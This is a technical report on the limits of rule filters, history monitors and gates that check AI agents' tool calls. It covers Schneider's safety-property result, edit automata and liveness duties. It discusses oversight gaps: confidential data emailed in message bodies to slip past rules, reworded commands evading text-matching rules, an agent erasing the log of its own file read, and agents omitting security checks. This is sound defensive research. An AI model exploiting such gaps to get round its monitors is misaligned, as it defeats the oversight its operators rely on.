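# Safety properties that action-level rule filters cannot express

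## What a rule filter is and what it sees

A rule filter is a program that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent can act on. When the agent proposes an action, the filter checks it against a list of fixed rules and either allows or blocks it. The filter is attractive because it is predictable. It treats the same action the same way in the same circumstances, however the model arrived at the proposal, whereas a language model may respond differently to the same request on different days or after reading an email or web page. But whoever writes the rules has to express each harm as a rule about one action at a time, and many harms cannot be expressed that way.

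### The agent loop

In this report, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search a drive, run a program or send a message. The model chooses which tool to use next. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes the process as a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as the text of a file or an error message, and a perception step turns it into a state. The model combines the state with the user's instruction and proposes an action. The action's effect on the world produces the next observation, and the loop continues until the agent ends the task.

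An action is a single tool call with its arguments, such as a payment call that specifies the invoice, amount and account. The state is the set of facts available when the agent proposes an action. A trace records the states and actions of one run in order: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, where sₙ is the final state. A requirement classifies runs, or sometimes whole sets of runs, as acceptable or unacceptable.

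The state is only a description, which can be wrong or incomplete. For example, a spreadsheet can contain everybody's salary without being labeled as salary data. Requirements also apply to whole runs, whereas a filter's rules apply to individual steps. The goal is to find rules for steps that stop every unacceptable run and allow nearly all acceptable ones, but sometimes no such rules exist.

### An assistant with three rules

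Suppose a small firm gives an assistant three tools. It can read files on the shared drive, send email, and pay invoices from the company account. The manager writes three rules:

1. Block any attempt to read a file in the payroll folder.
2. Block any email to an address outside the firm if it carries an attachment marked confidential.
3. Block any payment above $5,000 unless the ledger shows that the manager has approved the invoice.

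An employee asks the assistant to pay a printer's invoice and let the printer know. The assistant opens the $6,200 invoice and proposes to pay it. The ledger shows no approval, so the filter blocks the payment. The assistant emails the manager, who approves the invoice in the ledger, and then proposes the same payment. The filter allows it this time because the state has changed and the ledger now shows an approval.

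In a variant of this example, the assistant opens a price list marked confidential to check a figure before writing to the printer. It then types several of the prices into the body of its email. There is no attachment, so rule 2 doesn't match. Reading the price list and emailing the printer were each allowed. The problem is that the assistant read the list first and then included confidential prices in the email. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a very similar case, in which an agent preparing a report reads customer and financial records and then emails the result outside the company. A filter that scans message text could catch some of these emails, such as those containing a social security number, but it can't detect that the sender read a restricted database four steps earlier.

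### Four grades of checker

A checker's input limits what it can decide. Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function π(A, P, a, Σ), where A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the run so far, a is the proposed action and Σ is a record shared across all the agents in an organisation. The function returns the probability that the action would break the policy. They require it to be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce past decisions. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores P and Σ and checks only whether this agent may perform this type of action.

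Their scheme suggests a ladder, in which each grade of checker receives more than the one before.

| What the checker receives | Name | A requirement that needs this much |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action alone | Rule filter | Never open a file in the payroll folder |
| The action and the current state | Rule filter | Never pay more than $5,000 without approval in the ledger |
| The whole run so far | History monitor | Never email an outsider after opening a confidential file |
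| Several runs together | Cross-run comparison | The wording of emails to outsiders must not depend on anybody's salary |

State and history are less distinct than they appear in the table. The manager's approval is a past event, yet rule 3 needs no memory because the approval is recorded in the ledger. Any past event is part of the current state if it leaves a trace the filter can read. Kaptein and colleagues use the same fact to reduce the computation a history monitor needs. At each step, their proposed engine updates a few stored values instead of re-reading the whole run. These include the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched and whether a human has approved anything yet. The practical difference is that a history monitor keeps its own records, while a rule filter depends on whatever the environment happens to record.

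Comparing runs is also harder for some requirements than for others. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank in which an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Neither agent exceeds its permissions, and only someone with both agents' records can see the breach, but those records come from runs that took place. The requirement about salaries is harder to check because it depends on what the email would have said had the salaries been different, and the run that would show this may never happen.

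### Where existing mechanisms stand

A denylist needs only the proposed action as input. Anthropic's documentation describes the deny, ask and allow rules in Claude Code, a coding agent. Claude Code checks each tool call against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Claude Code enforces the rules, not the model, so instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits. Rules about shell commands match the text of the command. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names, because a command written differently can run the same program. For limits that do not depend on the wording, it recommends a sandbox, which restricts file and network access whatever the command says. Slides from UT Austin show the same layering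 in OpenAI's Codex, with approval rules on top of a boundary that the operating system enforces.

Permission prompts bring in a person who may well remember what happened ten steps ago, but the rule that triggers the prompt still checks only one call. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the run may already contain a violation by the time a reviewer is asked, and that a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a request that seems fine by itself.

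Companies also place such checks at a gateway. AWS applies rules written in a policy language called Cedar to all the agent tool traffic that passes through its gateway product. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar evaluates each request separately and gives identical requests the same answer, regardless of what came before. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can also use the history of tool calls to check whether something happened within a period, how often it happened, or what a series of amounts adds up to. However, evaluation can take longer as the log grows, and policies that use the history lose the automated analysis that Cedar offers, which partly explains why people still use filters with no memory.

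Engineers who work on learned controllers for robots and vehicles call their version of the rule filter a shield. It overrides an action when the current state makes that action dangerous. Some shields also use a model of the environment to predict the effects of an action several steps ahead.

AgentSpec is a rule language that Wang and colleagues built for language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what happens then). One example rule runs before any money transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model to reconsider. In driving, a rule can reset the following and overtaking distances when a vehicle is less than ten metres ahead. On tasks with a simulated household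 robot, hand-written rules reduced the completion of hazardous instructions to zero in all ten hazard categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

AgentSpec is a rule filter in practice, although its formal definition could make it a history monitor, because a check takes in the whole run so far. For a rule that fires before an action, Wang and colleagues state that the check needs only the current state and that action, and their worked examples stay within this limit.

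*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) is a history monitor in the full sense. It is designed for agents that run arbitrary commands on a computer, where the text of a command is a poor guide to what the command does. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds any outgoing network request, and infers from the traced system calls which files the command read, copied or tried to upload. It keeps a sensitivity label for every file and for the agent's working context, and propagates these labels as data moves. If the policy allows it, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the request. Otherwise it discards both.

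In Sistla and colleagues' leading example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory into the report file, and then repeats the same upload command. The problem is the same as with the confidential price list, but Tether tracks where the data went, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second. On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model and wrongly stopped 4.7% of the harmless runs.

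### Four ways to fail

A filter can let a harm through for four reasons, and the remedies differ greatly. The requirement may be impossible to state in the filter's terms, it may be possible to state but not to check in time, nobody may have written it down, or the filter may implement it incorrectly.

Faulty implementation is the easiest problem to deal with. InfoQ reports an example from the Dogwood announcement in which a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up the responses to earlier transfers allows all three, because no responses have arrived yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up the requests instead, and it then blocks the third. Tether also had implementation faults, mostly gaps in how it traced file operations. Sistla and colleagues found them by having an AI agent attack the system, and over three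 rounds of repairs the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero.

A filter can also miss a violation because nobody wrote a rule against it. The manager's list doesn't forbid paying the same invoice twice, for example, though checking the ledger would catch it. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps when they had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code, and some of the misses involved sensitive files that the examples had not mentioned. Even when someone does write a requirement down, its meaning can change when it is translated into a formal rule. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language were correct in meaning.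 Newer models may well translate better, but someone still has to identify the requirements.

A requirement can also be clear but impossible to check until after the action. The ledger will eventually show whether the assistant has broken the rule "Never pay for goods that fail to arrive", but only after the money has gone. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish checks before an action, which can prevent a violation, from checks on the log afterwards, which can only detect one. They note that a check made beforehand can use an action's inputs but not its output. Tether avoids this limit for file operations by running the command in a disposable layer and inspecting the result, but a payment can't be tested this way to find out whether the supplier will deliver.

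Even a careful author cannot express the remaining requirements in the filter's vocabulary. The price list is one of these for a rule filter but not for a history monitor, so whether a requirement can be expressed depends on what the checker receives. Such a requirement can be broken without an attacker. In an example from Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues' *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a clinical agent speeds up several hospital discharges, each with good reason, but together the decisions break a rule about total observation time. Giving the checker more memory would help there, but not in every case. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other can't be judged without reading the content itself, for instance because the agent makes a malicious change to code in a file it may edit. They conclude that no formal monitor could deal with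 these runs. Strictly, they found that the harm leaves no trace at the level of files, labels and network connections, where Tether's rules operate.

The boundaries between these failures are not sharp. Suppose the manager wants the assistant never to mislead a customer. A rule could block one misleading phrase, and after the next complaint another rule could block another. Each gap looks like an oversight, but if the list has no end, the requirement cannot be translated into conditions on the text of a single message. A failure that looks like lateness can also be a case of inexpressibility, when the facts needed to decide are never part of the state at the moment of decision. Better engineering can fix a faulty implementation, but if a requirement is inexpressible in this sense, either the checker must receive more information or the requirement's owner must settle for a different one.

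### "Safety property" as a technical term

In computer science, a safety property is a requirement of the form "nothing bad ever happens", where every violation has already occurred by some definite point in the run. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which covers anything that helps make a system safe. The technical term describes a requirement's form, not its importance. For example, "the assistant never sends an email on a Tuesday" is a safety property, although it makes nobody safer. A requirement that the assistant eventually pay the insurance premium is not one, even if missing the payment could ruin the firm.

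The literature on agents uses "safety property" in both senses. Dantas and colleagues use the broad sense, applying the term to any formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. Such formulas can require that something eventually occur. Sistla and colleagues use the narrow sense when they write that Tether is limited to enforcing safety properties of individual runs.

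## What a monitor can enforce

A history monitor can stop the leak of confidential prices that a rule filter lets through, but it can't enforce every requirement. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, in the technical sense, however much it remembers. The proof covers every mechanism that watches the steps of a running program and ends the run when the next step would break the requirement. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way, and a filter on an agent's tool calls works similarly.

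### Schneider's argument

Such a monitor has access only to the steps taken so far and the step about to happen. It has no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs. Schneider draws three conditions from this. In the notation below, S is a set of runs, R(S) means that S meets the requirement, and r(σ) means that the single run σ passes the monitor's test. The first i steps of σ are σ[..i], and τσ is the run that starts with the finite run τ and continues with σ.

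1. R(S) ⇔ ∀σ ∈ S: r(σ). A set of runs meets the requirement exactly when each run in it passes the test by itself, because the monitor watches one run at a time.
2. ¬r(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬r(τσ). Once a finite run fails the test, every continuation of it fails too, because the monitor cannot count on later steps to put things right.
3. ¬r(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬r(σ[..i]). A run that fails has already failed after some finite number of steps, because a monitor that rejects a run has to do so at some point.

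Condition 2 is the least obvious. Suppose a firm requires anyone who takes a contract out of the archive to put it back. A run that has taken a contract out but not yet returned it is unacceptable, although returning the contract would repair it. If the monitor lets the run continue and the program stops before returning the contract, the monitor has allowed an unacceptable run. To guarantee that this never happens, it would have to forbid taking contracts out, but then it would be enforcing a different requirement.

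If a run breaks the requirement, some finite beginning of it fails the test (condition 3), and every continuation of that beginning also fails (condition 2). That beginning is therefore a bad prefix. Since every violation has a bad prefix, the requirement is a safety property.

Access control meets the conditions, since the bad prefix is the run up to the forbidden operation. Availability, if it means that nobody waits forever for a resource, does not, because a user who is still waiting might yet get access. A ban on leaking a secret through the program's output already fails condition 1, because checking it requires comparing runs, as with the requirement about salaries.

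Schneider's monitor ends the run, whereas a filter on an agent usually refuses the call and lets the agent try something else. Schneider notes that a monitor that can either end the run or refuse the step enforces the same class of requirements as one that can only end the run, and that a monitor that can only refuse enforces fewer. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) applies the point to a gate that refuses a wrong booking and lets the agent continue. The gate can prevent a wrong action but cannot make the agent take the right one, and the remaining failures are omissions.

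Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a system that turns a rule about the order of tool calls into a small automaton and uses it both to block calls during a run and to grade the log afterwards. They proved that the live check and the log grading agree if the rule is a safety property and the environment behaves as the rule assumes. With other rules, the log can reveal a violation that the live check never had a chance to block.

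### An automaton with two states

Schneider also defined the security automaton, a way to write down such requirements. It reads the program's steps one at a time and moves between its own states. If it has no move for the next step, the monitor ends the run. The standard example, "no Send after FileRead", forbids sending messages after reading a file and needs two states.

| Automaton's state | Next step | What happens | New state |
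|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | FileRead | Step goes ahead | File read |
| No file read yet | Anything else, including Send | Step goes ahead | No file read yet |
| File read | Send | No move exists, so the run ends | – |
| File read | Anything else | Step goes ahead | File read |

A rule filter cannot store the first column. Suppose that reading a file changes nothing in the state that the filter receives, and compare two runs. In one, the agent sends a message straight away, which the policy permits. In the other, it reads a file first and then sends the same message, which the policy forbids. When the agent proposes the message, the filter receives the same action and state in both runs, so any rule must give the same decision in both. If the filter allows the message, it lets the forbidden run through, and if it blocks the message, it stops the permitted run.

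As with the manager's approval in the ledger, the rule would be exact if the filter could consult a log of file reads. Tether's sensitivity labels serve the same purpose, so each of its rules only needs to test one action against the current labels. Sistla and colleagues define the labels so that reading a file raises the label on the agent's working context to at least the file's level, and no later step lowers it.

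Some rules depend on what an earlier call returned as well as on the fact that it took place. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund "the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can write the recipient and the amount into a rule beforehand, because the agent learns them only by reading the transactions. A list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to anyone. The exact rule is that the agent must list the transactions first, and may then send money only if the recipient and the amount both appear in last week's transactions.

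Schneider warns that the automaton captures the policy only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep in the system. He also warns that the program must not be able to alter the automaton's variables. A rule filter that relies on the environment's log is especially vulnerable to this kind of tampering, because an agent with write access to the log can erase the record of the read.

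### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

By the theorem, every property a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may go without a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because every violation has a bad prefix, which ends when the time runs out. A monitor can't prevent the violation, because halting the program doesn't stop time from passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting the program stops the count, so a monitor can enforce the rule.

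A monitor must also be able to compute its test on every finite run. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that the class of safety properties that meet this condition is still only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. Memory matters less in practice. A rule that compares a number with the sum of all its earlier values needs unbounded storage, but Schneider saw no sign that real policies need much.

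*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned the clock example into a general theory. It divides actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe. No monitor can prevent a clock tick, and most can't prevent an administrator's decision to change somebody's permissions.

Two of their policies show the effect. The first forbids a login for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed, so the policy is enforceable. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request, and it is not enforceable. After a request and three ticks, the run is still acceptable, so the monitor has to allow it, but a fourth tick without a delivery violates the policy. Refusing the request would avoid this, but it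 would also stop runs in which the delivery would have come on time.

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold. Every violation must have a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action. An algorithm must be able to decide whether any given finite run is the beginning of an acceptable one. The empty run, in which nothing has happened yet, must be acceptable. Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

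For the assistant in the small firm, incoming mail, the time of day and the manager's changes of mind are only observable, meaning that a filter can detect them but cannot prevent them. The filter can therefore enforce "no payment after the manager has withdrawn approval" but not "no withdrawal of approval after the payment", although both rules only restrict the order of two events.

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a monitor inside the Linux kernel that can intercept some events before they happen but learns of others only afterwards. The system checks each policy in advance and accepts a blocking rule only if the monitor can intercept the violation in time. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet and colleagues (2024) describe how some enforcers can cause actions as well as suppress them.

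Basin and colleagues show that the language used to write policies determines whether a program can check if a monitor could enforce them. Such a program exists for policies that a finite automaton can describe, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the policy. No program can do this for every policy that an automaton with a stack can describe. The stack is needed for a rule such as "after a failure, undo every step in reverse order".

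### Holding actions back

Schneider's limit only partly applies to a monitor that can cause or delay actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, compare monitors by two standards that most later work has kept. A monitor is sound if every run it outputs meets the requirement. It is transparent if it outputs every run that already met the requirement unchanged or replaces it with an equivalent one. They prove that monitors that can only accept an action or end the run can soundly and transparently enforce exactly the safety properties that are decidable on finite runs and hold for the empty run.

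The edit automaton is a stronger monitor than Schneider's because it can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions that it did not. Take the requirement that any run which does anything must eventually perform an audit. Schneider's monitor cannot enforce this, because no finite run violates it permanently: the audit could always come next. The edit automaton suppresses and stores each action, while indicating to the program that the action succeeded. When the program performs the audit, the automaton releases everything in its original order. If the audit never comes, nothing is released, and the resulting empty run satisfies the requirement.

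The trick works for every requirement in a class that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, except those that the automaton cannot compute or that rule out the empty run. In this class, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps passing through points at which it would be acceptable to stop. The automaton can empty the store at each of those points. The class includes all safety properties and some liveness properties, but it excludes the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program might always open the next file before closing the last one, so that every file is eventually closed but at least one is always open. The automaton would hold the whole run back forever, even though the run is acceptable.

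An edit automaton gets its power from pretending to the program that an action has happened while it decides whether to allow it. This is impossible for many of an agent's actions, as Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide that the email should not be sent, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Delaying an action also changes its effect if that effect depends on timing. Basin and colleagues add that it is unclear how an edit automaton would interact with a real system in general. Tether's disposable layer similarly delays effects, but only for one command at a time.

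### What a gate can enforce for a tool-using agent

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) starts from the actions for which pretence fails. It defines a gate as a program that receives the effects of the agent's actions so far and the next proposed action, and must immediately allow that action, block it or replace it with another. Allowed actions cannot be undone. The gate may also ask an oracle a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message contains personal data. This theorem assumes that the oracle is always right, although no learned judge is.

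Ray requires a gate to be sound and strictly transparent. Strict transparency means that if the agent's proposals form an acceptable run, the gate must allow each one unaltered as soon as the agent makes it. Under these conditions, a gate can enforce a requirement that at least one run satisfies if and only if the requirement is a safety property and the gate can recognise which finite runs contain no bad prefix.

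One half of the proof is by construction. The gate tracks the run so far and blocks exactly the actions that would complete a bad prefix. Every run it allows is therefore acceptable, and it never blocks an action in an acceptable run.

The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose that a gate enforces a requirement that is not a safety property. Then some run x breaks the requirement although none of its finite beginnings is a bad prefix, so each of those beginnings is also the beginning of some acceptable run. Now suppose the agent proposes the steps of x one at a time. At each step, the actions allowed so far and the proposed action together begin some acceptable run, so transparency requires the gate to allow the proposed action. The gate therefore allows all of x, which breaks the requirement, so the gate is not sound, contrary to the assumption.

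Randomizing a gate's decisions does not enlarge the class of properties it can enforce, because transparency still requires it to allow each step of x with probability one, and therefore the whole of x with probability one. Letting the gate substitute another action does not enlarge the class either, although a good substitute may leave the user better off than a block would. Gates are strictly weaker than edit automata, because only edit automata can hold back a payment until its confirmation arrives.

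The theorem treats a block as having no consequences, but an agent reads the refusal and changes its plan, sometimes for the worse. The effects that reach the world still contain no bad prefix, though the theorem doesn't cover how useful the rest of the run will be.

### Rules that count

Many useful rules for agents involve counting, such as a cap on the day's transfers to any one recipient. A gate can apply such a rule by keeping running totals. Whether anyone can analyse the rules before using them is a separate question. Ray asks about the simplest check a rule author might want, which is whether the set of rules would stop at least one sequence of actions, since a rule that can never fire is probably a mistake.

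For some rule languages, no program can answer that question in every case. This is true of any language with two counters that can go up and down and that a rule can test for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so Ray constructs, for any given program, a set of rules that blocks something exactly when the program halts. A program that could always answer the question would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The gate can still apply the rules, because at each step it only has to update two numbers and check the result.

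The check becomes possible again if the counters never go down and each test compares one counter, perhaps with the proposed amount added, to a fixed number. Each recipient can have separate counters as long as the rules for one recipient don't depend on another's totals. These restrictions make the analysis finite. With a cap of $5,000, the checker can treat all totals above the cap as the same, so in whole dollars it has to consider only the values from 0 to 5,000 and "over". And since recipients don't interact, if the agent can exceed the cap for any recipient, it can do so in a run that involves only that recipient. The problem is then in PSPACE, so the checker can always reach an answer, though it may be slow in the worst case.

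This decidable class covers many rules companies want, such as spending caps, rate limits, a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, and a requirement that users log in before they open a record. It also covers daily limits if a trusted clock stamps each action with its date. The class excludes balances that refunds can reduce, because their counters go down, and it excludes a rule that spending on one supplier may not exceed spending on another.

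### Over-blocking

Under these theorems, a filter can still enforce a stricter rule than the one its owner wants. Schneider notes in the same paper that if every run that passes a stricter test also passes the original one, a monitor for the stricter test also enforces the original requirement. At the extreme, the filter blocks everything. The drawback is over-blocking, in which the stricter rule also stops acceptable runs. Ray measures over-blocking per action, as the probability that the gate alters a proposal given that the proposal was compliant.

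Engineers often over-block deliberately. According to Schneider, monitors that claim to prevent information leaks do so by enforcing a stricter policy that is a safety property. Tether treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as having copied data between them, even if the two are unrelated. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that refuses an action whenever it cannot evaluate a relevant rule, so missing evidence never counts as permission.

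How many acceptable runs a stricter rule blocks depends on the rule and on what the agent usually does. Suppose the small firm's assistant does 1,000 runs a month, and the manager wants it never to email an outsider after opening a confidential file. The assistant emails an outsider in 400 runs and opens a confidential file in 120. In 20 runs it opens the file and then sends the email, so the other 980 runs are acceptable. Because the filter has no memory and the state contains no record of past reads, the manager has two obvious rules to choose from.

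| Rule | Forbidden runs stopped | Acceptable runs stopped | Share of acceptable runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every email to an outsider | 20 | 380 | 38.8% |
| Block every opening of a confidential file | 20 | 100 | 10.2% |
| History monitor with the exact rule | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Both memoryless rules are sound. The ban on outside email stops 19 acceptable runs for each forbidden one, and the ban on opening files stops five. If an employee needs ten minutes to finish each task the filter stops, the ban on opening files uses up nearly 17 hours of work a month, which may be worthwhile if one leak could lose the firm a customer. The ratio also depends on how common forbidden runs are. If there were two instead of 20 and the other figures stayed the same, the ban on opening files would stop 118 acceptable runs, or 59 for each forbidden one.

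The measured disruption to agents' work varies just as widely. Tether stopped fewer than 5% of harmless runs, whereas a gate that Ray built around a small learned judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4% but blocked 78% of all calls. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which a gate with fixed rules increased the share of completed tasks, because the actions it blocked would have silently corrupted data that the agent needed later.

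The theorems rule out exact enforcement. If a requirement is not a safety property, every sound gate stops some acceptable run, because at some point along the bad run x the gate has to refuse a step that an acceptable run would also have taken. The same reasoning applies to a rule filter and a requirement about the past, whenever the filter cannot distinguish an acceptable run from a forbidden one at the decisive step. Neither result shows how many acceptable runs are lost, and the number might be too small to matter, such as one in a million.

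There may also be no best rule for a monitor to enforce. For example, an agent might be required to finish eventually. A monitor can enforce a limit of 100 steps, but it then stops tasks that would have finished on step 101. A limit of 200 stops fewer acceptable runs, and any limit can be raised further and still meet the requirement.

Over-blocking cannot enforce every requirement. Blocking every action satisfies a requirement only if the agent can acceptably do nothing, whatever happens in the rest of the world. A sound filter always exists for such a requirement, though it may be useless. But if an insurance premium is due on Friday and only the assistant will pay it, no rule is strict enough to ensure payment, because the filter has nothing to block when the agent proposes nothing.

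## Duties left undone

If the assistant never pays the insurance premium, the firm loses its cover even though the assistant has taken no forbidden action. The requirement it broke asks for something good to happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave such requirements a formal definition. A requirement is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that meets it:

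∀α ∈ S*: ∃β ∈ S∞: αβ ∈ P

Here S* is the set of finite sequences of states, S∞ is the set of infinite ones, and P is the set of runs that meet the requirement. A run that ends counts as infinite, with its last state repeated forever. The assistant could still pay the premium after any finite delay, so "the assistant eventually pays" has no bad prefix.

Alpern and Schneider argue that the definition of liveness cannot be any looser. If some beginning of an execution had no acceptable continuation, reaching it would already be a bad event, and the requirement would be partly a safety property. Their examples of liveness include a program that terminates, a server that eventually answers every request, and a process that makes progress infinitely often. In the last example, the good thing is an endless series of events, whereas a violation of a safety property always happens at a definite point.

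### Splitting a duty in two

Most real duties mix safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on single runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every run with no bad prefix, and the liveness part contains every run that either meets the requirement or has a bad prefix. A run in both has no bad prefix, so it must meet the requirement.

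The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that belongs to it. If the beginning is a bad prefix, all its continuations belong by definition. Otherwise, at least one continuation meets the requirement and therefore belongs.

Suppose the manager tells the assistant to pay the premium after she approves it, but not before and not twice. The safety part is that the assistant must not pay before approval or pay a second time. The liveness part is that it must eventually pay after approval. A rule filter can enforce the safety part if the ledger records approvals and payments, but an assistant that does nothing also satisfies that part.

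Every run satisfies the safety part of the bare duty "eventually pay the premium", so the filter has nothing to enforce. The split is also not unique, since Alpern and Schneider show that any requirement on a system with at least two states is also the conjunction of two liveness properties. Someone who wants a filter to enforce as much of a duty as possible should therefore use the first split, whose safety part contains exactly what a filter could enforce.

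### Why blocking does not help

A filter removes steps from a run, so it can't supply the missing step when a duty is neglected. In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid an online seller, an automaton blocks every step by the seller except delivering the service. The seller can still avoid delivering if it stops operating.

Xiao and colleagues built something similar for agents. A rule can require that the agent's next action after some trigger be a particular tool call. Their monitor prompts the agent to make that call and rejects any other. If the session ends before the agent makes the call, the monitor can only record a failure.

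Ray uses an example to distinguish a gate from a monitor that can hold actions back. The example requires that every payment eventually be followed by a confirmation. A run that makes a payment and then does nothing forever violates this requirement, but it has no bad prefix, because a confirmation could still come after any finite part of the run.

When the agent proposes its first payment, the gate can allow it, block it, or substitute another action. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and nobody can take the payment back. If the gate blocks it, the gate may have stopped an agent that would have confirmed on the next step. Substituting a different action would alter an acceptable run, and substituting an equivalent payment would raise the same problem again.

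An edit automaton avoids this choice by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releasing both. In the small firm, this would work if the assistant could write the confirmation email before the payment went through. It would fail if the email had to quote the bank's reference number, which doesn't exist until the bank receives the payment. The firm could instead give the assistant a single tool that pays and then sends the confirmation. That moves the duty from the agent to the tool's code, which has to handle the case where the payment succeeds but the email fails.

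The confirmation duty arises only if the assistant pays somebody, so a filter could enforce it by blocking all payments, though this would make the assistant less useful. Blocking actions cannot ensure that the assistant pays the premium, because the premium is due whatever the assistant does.

### Adding a deadline

The usual fix is to set a deadline, which turns the liveness property into a safety property, as in Schneider's example of a maximum waiting time. The duty to "pay the premium by noon on Friday" has a bad prefix, which ends at noon on Friday with the premium unpaid. A monitor can detect the omission at that moment but cannot prevent it, because the monitor cannot stop time from passing.

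A monitor can enforce a limit counted in steps, but this is little use to the firm. If the assistant must pay the premium within 100 steps, the monitor can end the run after step 100, but the premium will still be unpaid. Schneider notes that refusing a single step and letting the program continue would not work for such a rule, because any other step would also exceed the limit.

A deadline is still useful if something other than the filter can act when it passes. The manager could set an internal deadline of noon on Wednesday. If the ledger shows no payment by then, a scheduler alerts her or starts a bank transfer. The firm then relies on the manager or the scheduler to perform the duty, and the monitor detects the missing payment early enough for them to act. The fallback also needs a safeguard, because the assistant might pay on Thursday after the scheduler has already paid. A filter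 can prevent this because "no second payment" is a rule that forbids an action.

An automatic fallback works well for paying a premium because the recipient, amount and date are known in advance. A fixed program can also acknowledge a customer's complaint, but somebody still has to work out a proper answer.

### Duties to perform before finishing

Agents often have duties with no set date, such as "delete the temporary copy of the customer list before you finish". This is equivalent to "do not finish while the copy exists", which is a safety property about one action. Even a rule filter with no memory can enforce it, provided that ending the task is a call that passes through the filter and the filter can check whether the copy exists. Xiao and colleagues' monitor takes the weaker step of listing the pending duties at the end of a session and prompting the agent to perform them.

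A rule about finishing applies only when the agent tries to finish. If the agent crashes, uses up its budget, or waits for a reply that never comes, it leaves the copy on the drive without breaking the rule. A monitor can also cause the omission by ending the run for some other reason before the agent has cleaned up.

The filter also needs a list of the duties still open. For a temporary file, the list is short and the same every time. In more varied work, the duties depend on what the agent has done, so nobody can list them all beforehand. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether language models can compile the list from the record of a run.

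Feng and colleagues first looked at how common such omissions are. They used SusVibes, a benchmark for coding agents that tests separately whether the code works and whether it is secure. They took the runs that had produced working code and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the causes of the security failures. With GLM-5.3 as the agent's model, 56.92% of the runs left a safety-critical action undone and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. A run could count in both categories.

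In one run, the agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. It stopped once the tests passed, without adding a server check to reject expired sessions, so an expired cookie could still log somebody in. Feng and colleagues count this as an omission, but one could also describe it as the forbidden action of submitting login code that accepts expired sessions. The percentages depend on such choices and on one model's labels. They are good evidence that omissions are common in coding work, but weaker evidence of the exact ratio. Describing the omission as a forbidden action would not help a rule filter much, because the filter would still have to recognise that the check was missing.

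For the main test, Feng and colleagues collected 5,684 runs by agents on software tasks and selected 240. Half ended with at least one duty outstanding (339 in total), and the other half ended with none. Two experienced engineers independently reviewed the model-written lists of duties. They agreed on the complete list in 82.2% of cases, and in the rest they either resolved their disagreements or discarded the run.

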